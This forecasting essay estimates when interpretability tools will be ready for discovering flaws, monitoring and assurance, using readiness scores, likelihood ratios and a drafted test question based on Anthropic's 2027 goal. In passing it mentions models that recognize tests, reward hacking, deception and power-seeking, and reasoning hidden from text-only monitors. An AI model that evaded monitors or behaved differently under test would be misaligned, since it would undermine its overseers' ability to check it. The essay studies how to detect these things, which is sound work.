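The table scores the three uses as they stood in early December 2026, on the nine readiness levels and Mankins's five levels of difficulty.

| Use | Readiness | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 6 | 2 | Tools have worked in a real audit before a model's release, but nobody has run the large contest the question calls for |
| Monitoring | 4 | 3 | Probes detect unfamiliar attacks well, but explaining what they respond to is still laboratory work |
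| Assurance | No score | 5 | Nobody can tell when a list of dangerous mechanisms is complete |

A generous assessor could give discovery a 7, because the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 took place in the real setting. The low difficulty score reflects how researchers have been improving the tools. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic described a better version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original method averages over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it was more reliable at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The researchers had found a cause, removed it and measured the gain, as one would expect with an engineering obstacle.

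For monitoring, the question's limit of one false alarm in 10,000 is harder to meet than the earlier results suggest. DeepMind's linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, but even at exactly 0.999, an average of ten in 10,000 harmless prompts would rank above a randomly chosen harmful one. DeepMind's test set was also too small to show whether the probe meets the limit. By the same arithmetic as for driverless cars, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that it does.

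The monitoring question therefore involves two obstacles, the false alarms and the explanation of the probe. If each has a difficulty of 3, Mankins's rule of thumb gives an 80% chance of overcoming each, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for both.

Companies already have to argue that their models are safe without the proof that assurance would provide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is very unlikely in the models it covers. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, on how the company trained these models, and on its alignment assessment. Interpretability can contribute to such an assessment, but the argument doesn't depend on a complete account of the model's internal mechanisms. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic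 believes.

### Updating on the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Here the two explanations are that the remaining obstacle is engineering and that it is fundamental. The forecaster asks how probable the evidence would be in each case and divides the first probability by the second:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{engineering})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{fundamental})}$$

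Odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so 50% is odds of 1. A ratio above 1 favours engineering, and a ratio near 1 means the evidence hardly matters. The table applies this to monitoring, starting from 50%.

| Evidence | If engineering | If fundamental | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe did almost perfectly on unfamiliar jailbreaks | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Cheap probes detect reward hacking in real time | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
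| Detectors that people can explain usually lose to ordinary probes | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Companies working on interpretability are optimistic | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 2.0 × 1.3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.56, or a probability of 61%. This is close to the 64% from the difficulty scores, but the agreement means little if the same person chose both sets of numbers.

The companies' optimism has a ratio close to 1 because they would probably express it whether the remaining obstacles were engineering or fundamental. Anthropic benefits if customers and governments believe that it will be able to understand its models, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. Google DeepMind's team had built a large public collection of autoencoders before it gave the method a lower priority. If such a team would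 lower the priority half the time when the obstacle was fundamental and a fifth of the time when it was engineering, the ratio would be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

Forecasts from people with a stake can still be useful, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for events the leaders expected within six months would have worked well. Those predictions were mostly about AI capabilities, which companies measure constantly and spend heavily on. For a safety goal with a smaller budget and a vaguer measure, even tripling the promised time may not be enough.

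Counting the same evidence twice can distort a forecast more than choosing a ratio badly. DeepMind's decision about autoencoders followed largely from its comparison of them with linear probes, so a forecaster who has counted the comparison should not also count the decision. The second row of the evidence table has a modest ratio because probes for reward hacking and probes for harmful intent use the same technique, so success with one made success with the other more likely. If the third row had treated the defeats of autoencoders in two separate studies and the defeat of neurons as three independent results, its ratio would have been 0.5³, or 0.125, and the final probability would have dropped from 61% to 28%.

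The change of direction at the two labs raises the same problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. The two teams read each other's work and face similar models and deadlines. Their announcements are also better evidence of where effort will go than of whether full understanding is possible, so they should mainly affect the estimate of timing.

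### Combining the numbers

The forecast is a weighted average of two cases:

$$P(\text{done}) = P(E)\,P(\text{done} \mid E) + P(F)\,P(\text{done} \mid F)$$

*E* means that the obstacle is engineering, *F* means that it is fundamental, and "done" means done by the date in the question. The probabilities *P*(*E*) and *P*(*F*) add up to 1.

For monitoring, the update gives *P*(*E*) of about 0.6. The next input is the chance of finishing by the end of 2028 if the obstacle is engineering. Suppose that a team starting now planned to take 14 months. NASA programmes that began at level 4 took 78% longer than planned on average, which would turn 14 months into 25, all the time there is. That makes finishing in time roughly an even chance. An outside tester also has to run the test. If the chance of that is 80%, the input is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the obstacle is fundamental, someone has to find a new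 idea and get it working within two years, to which the example gives a probability of 0.1. The result is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

A forecast of 28% is below the overall success rates in the three main records of past forecasts (37%, 48% and 76%). This is acceptable because the question has a strict threshold and a short deadline, and requires an explanation as well as a working detector. Without these reasons, the gap would be a sign that one of the inputs was too low.

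The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the obstacle is engineering | 0.4 | 22% | 0.8 | 34% |
| Chance of finishing in time if it is engineering | 0.2 | 16% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Chance of finishing in time if it is fundamental | 0.02 | 25% | 0.3 | 36% |

Someone who thinks the obstacle is probably fundamental and someone who is fairly sure it is engineering differ by only 12 percentage points in their forecasts. Disagreement about the schedule produces a gap of 24 points. For this question, finding out who is funding the work and whether anyone plans to test it would therefore be more useful than arguing further about whether the obstacle is fundamental or engineering.

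This is because the formula multiplies any change in *P*(*E*) by the difference between the two conditional probabilities. Here that difference is 0.3, so moving *P*(*E*) by ten percentage points moves the forecast by three. If a new idea could arrive as quickly as a refinement, the kind of obstacle that remained would not affect the date.

By contrast, the forecast for assurance by the end of 2030 depends most on how quickly new ideas arrive, because the obstacle is given a 90% chance of being fundamental. With a 10% chance that it is engineering, a 30% chance of finishing in time if it is, and a 3% chance if it isn't, the forecast is about 6%.

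### Whether AI research makes fundamental obstacles faster

All the delays and success rates so far come from a time when people did the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and forecasters have badly misjudged how fast they would improve at some kinds of work. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, in November 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

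Some forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other benchmarks it covers were fairly close too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which had looked very aggressive when they published it. Measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later analysis raised this to about 75%. People predicted next year's benchmark scores far better than they predicted when famous open problems would be solved, so the largest errors were about obstacles that seemed to need new ideas.

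One of these was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years when OpenAI released one in October 2026, along with hundreds of other results. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Moshkovitz describes the proof's central construction as a "completely new bizarre code", which makes it a new idea rather than a refinement of a known method. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

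The usual explanation for this speed is that mathematical answers can be checked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis includes 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that verifies every step of an argument. When OpenAI released its October results, hardly anyone had understood the proofs, but some had already been verified in Lean. An AI system can try many strange ideas if a machine can reject the bad ones with almost no effort. On this view, a fundamental problem can now be solved quickly in any field with a reliable checker.

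The argument is right about what has changed. A good checker greatly raises the chance that a new idea arrives soon, but even in mathematics it doesn't guarantee one. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 major problems and produced 372 results. More than 90% of the problems remained unsolved after that round, although their answers were just as checkable.

Lean also checks only that a proof fits a formal statement. Leech and colleagues note that somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. In mathematics this usually takes little work, because experts agree on what the problem means. Aaronson limits his claim about the effect on researchers' careers to those who care about "crisply-stated problems".

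How well the argument applies to interpretability depends on what interpretability is used for. Researchers can check discovery fairly well by planting flaws in thousands of copies of a model and counting how many an AI agent finds. The agent can then try new methods and keep the ones that score best. Its methods might become specialized in the kinds of flaws people know how to plant, so researchers need to add new kinds to the test from time to time.

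Labelled conversations show how often a monitoring probe makes mistakes, but there is no similar check for the requirement that people can explain what the probe responds to. If AI systems wrote the explanations and other models graded them, training would favour explanations that sounded right. Autoencoders trained on a network that had learned nothing still yielded convincing feature descriptions, so a convincing explanation is not enough. A better check is whether the explanation predicts how the probe responds to new text, though this only covers the texts that somebody tries.

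Assurance has no checker comparable to Lean, which can verify that a proof holds for every case the theorem mentions. Tests cover only the mechanisms somebody thought to plant. More fundamentally, nobody has defined "this model contains no dangerous mechanism" precisely enough for a machine to check it. AI systems can propose definitions, but choosing among them requires judging what people want to rule out. Until there is a good definition, more research labour will mostly produce explanations that nobody can verify.

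For monitoring, it therefore seems reasonable to raise the chance of finishing in time from 0.4 to 0.5 if the obstacle is engineering and from 0.1 to 0.25 if it is fundamental, which raises the forecast from 28% to 40%. The gap between the two cases shrinks from 0.3 to 0.25, so it matters slightly less which kind of obstacle it is. For assurance, raising the chance from 0.3 to 0.4 in the engineering case and from 0.03 to 0.06 in the fundamental case takes the forecast from about 6% to 9%. If a checkable definition raised the chance in the fundamental case to 0.2, the forecast would be 22%, so a good definition would improve the assurance forecast more than another hundredfold increase in the number of labelled features.

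A forecaster should make this adjustment only once. It applies to the NASA delays because those projects used no AI labour. A trend measured during 2026 already includes the work of AI agents, so the forecaster should adjust it only for further acceleration.

AI systems can also help with the forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that it is still unclear whether they can make good conditional forecasts. The chance of finishing in time *if* the obstacle is engineering is a conditional forecast, so it would be sensible to ask an AI forecaster for the overall probability and compare it with the formula's result, but not yet to rely on it for the separate inputs.

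### Anthropic's aim for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He attached no probability to this goal. His separate prediction was a strong bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Missing the 2027 goal would not refute that bet.

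Several terms in the goal need definitions. "By 2027" could mean the start of that year, which is less than a month away, or the end. "Most" needs a list of problems to count, and "reliably" needs an error rate. It is also unclear whether interpretability has to find the problems by itself or can work alongside other methods.

Anthropic has since written better goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one from February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The method had to work against the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said how it would make the comparison, stated "moderate confidence" and warned that progress might be hard to predict. It declared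 the goal met on 6 October. Anthropic judged the result itself, but outsiders could see what it had promised.

A version of the 2027 aim that could be resolved in the same way might read as follows:

> By 31 December 2027, will an independent organization publish a test on a leading Anthropic model in which teams using interpretability detect more than half of at least 50 different problems?

The following conditions would go with it:

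- The organization fixes the list in advance. It includes tendencies to deceive, to seek power and to give way to jailbreaks, and at least ten of the problems arose in ordinary training instead of being planted.
- A problem counts as detected only if at least nine of ten separate teams find it without knowing what is on the list.
- The teams wrongly report a problem in no more than one in ten of the comparison models that lack it.
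- Control teams that can't look inside the model detect fewer problems, so that interpretability deserves the credit.
- If nobody publishes such a test, the answer is no.

This is harder than the discovery question and easier than assurance, because the teams can miss almost half of the problems and still pass. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the obstacle is engineering. Suppose also that, allowing for AI labour, the chance of reaching the standard by the end of 2027 is 30% if the obstacle is engineering and 10% if it isn't. The chance that Anthropic's models and tools could pass is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 22%. If there is a 50% chance that somebody runs and publishes the test in time, the question has about an 11% chance of resolving yes. Anthropic is much more likely to announce that it has met the goal by some standard of its own, and a forecaster should treat that as a separate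 question.

Anthropic's recent change in priorities helps this goal more than it hurts it, because the team now works more on catching misbehaviour and less on complete explanations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes control teams that can only read the model's text less effective, so interpretability has a better chance of showing an advantage. However, Lindsey's team has spent much of its recent effort working out, after the fact, why models misbehaved, which suggests that existing tools didn't flag those problems early enough to prevent them.

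Several developments would raise the estimate:

- An outside organization announces a funded test with a date. If this raised the chance of publication to 90%, the forecast would go from 11% to about 20%.
- Anthropic's reports on new models repeatedly describe problems that interpretability found before behavioural tests did.
- A detector that people can explain beats ordinary probes on new kinds of attack.
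- AI agents that can look inside a model find planted flaws more often than agents that have only the training data, in a contest run by outsiders.

Others would lower it:

- Outsiders or ordinary activity logs keep revealing serious problems that Anthropic's internal tools had missed.
- Tools that worked on one model need months of repair when the next design appears.
- Detection rates stay high for planted flaws but turn out much lower for flaws that arose in training.
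- Anthropic replaces the aim with a narrower one or moves its date.
- Nobody has announced a suitable test by the middle of 2027.
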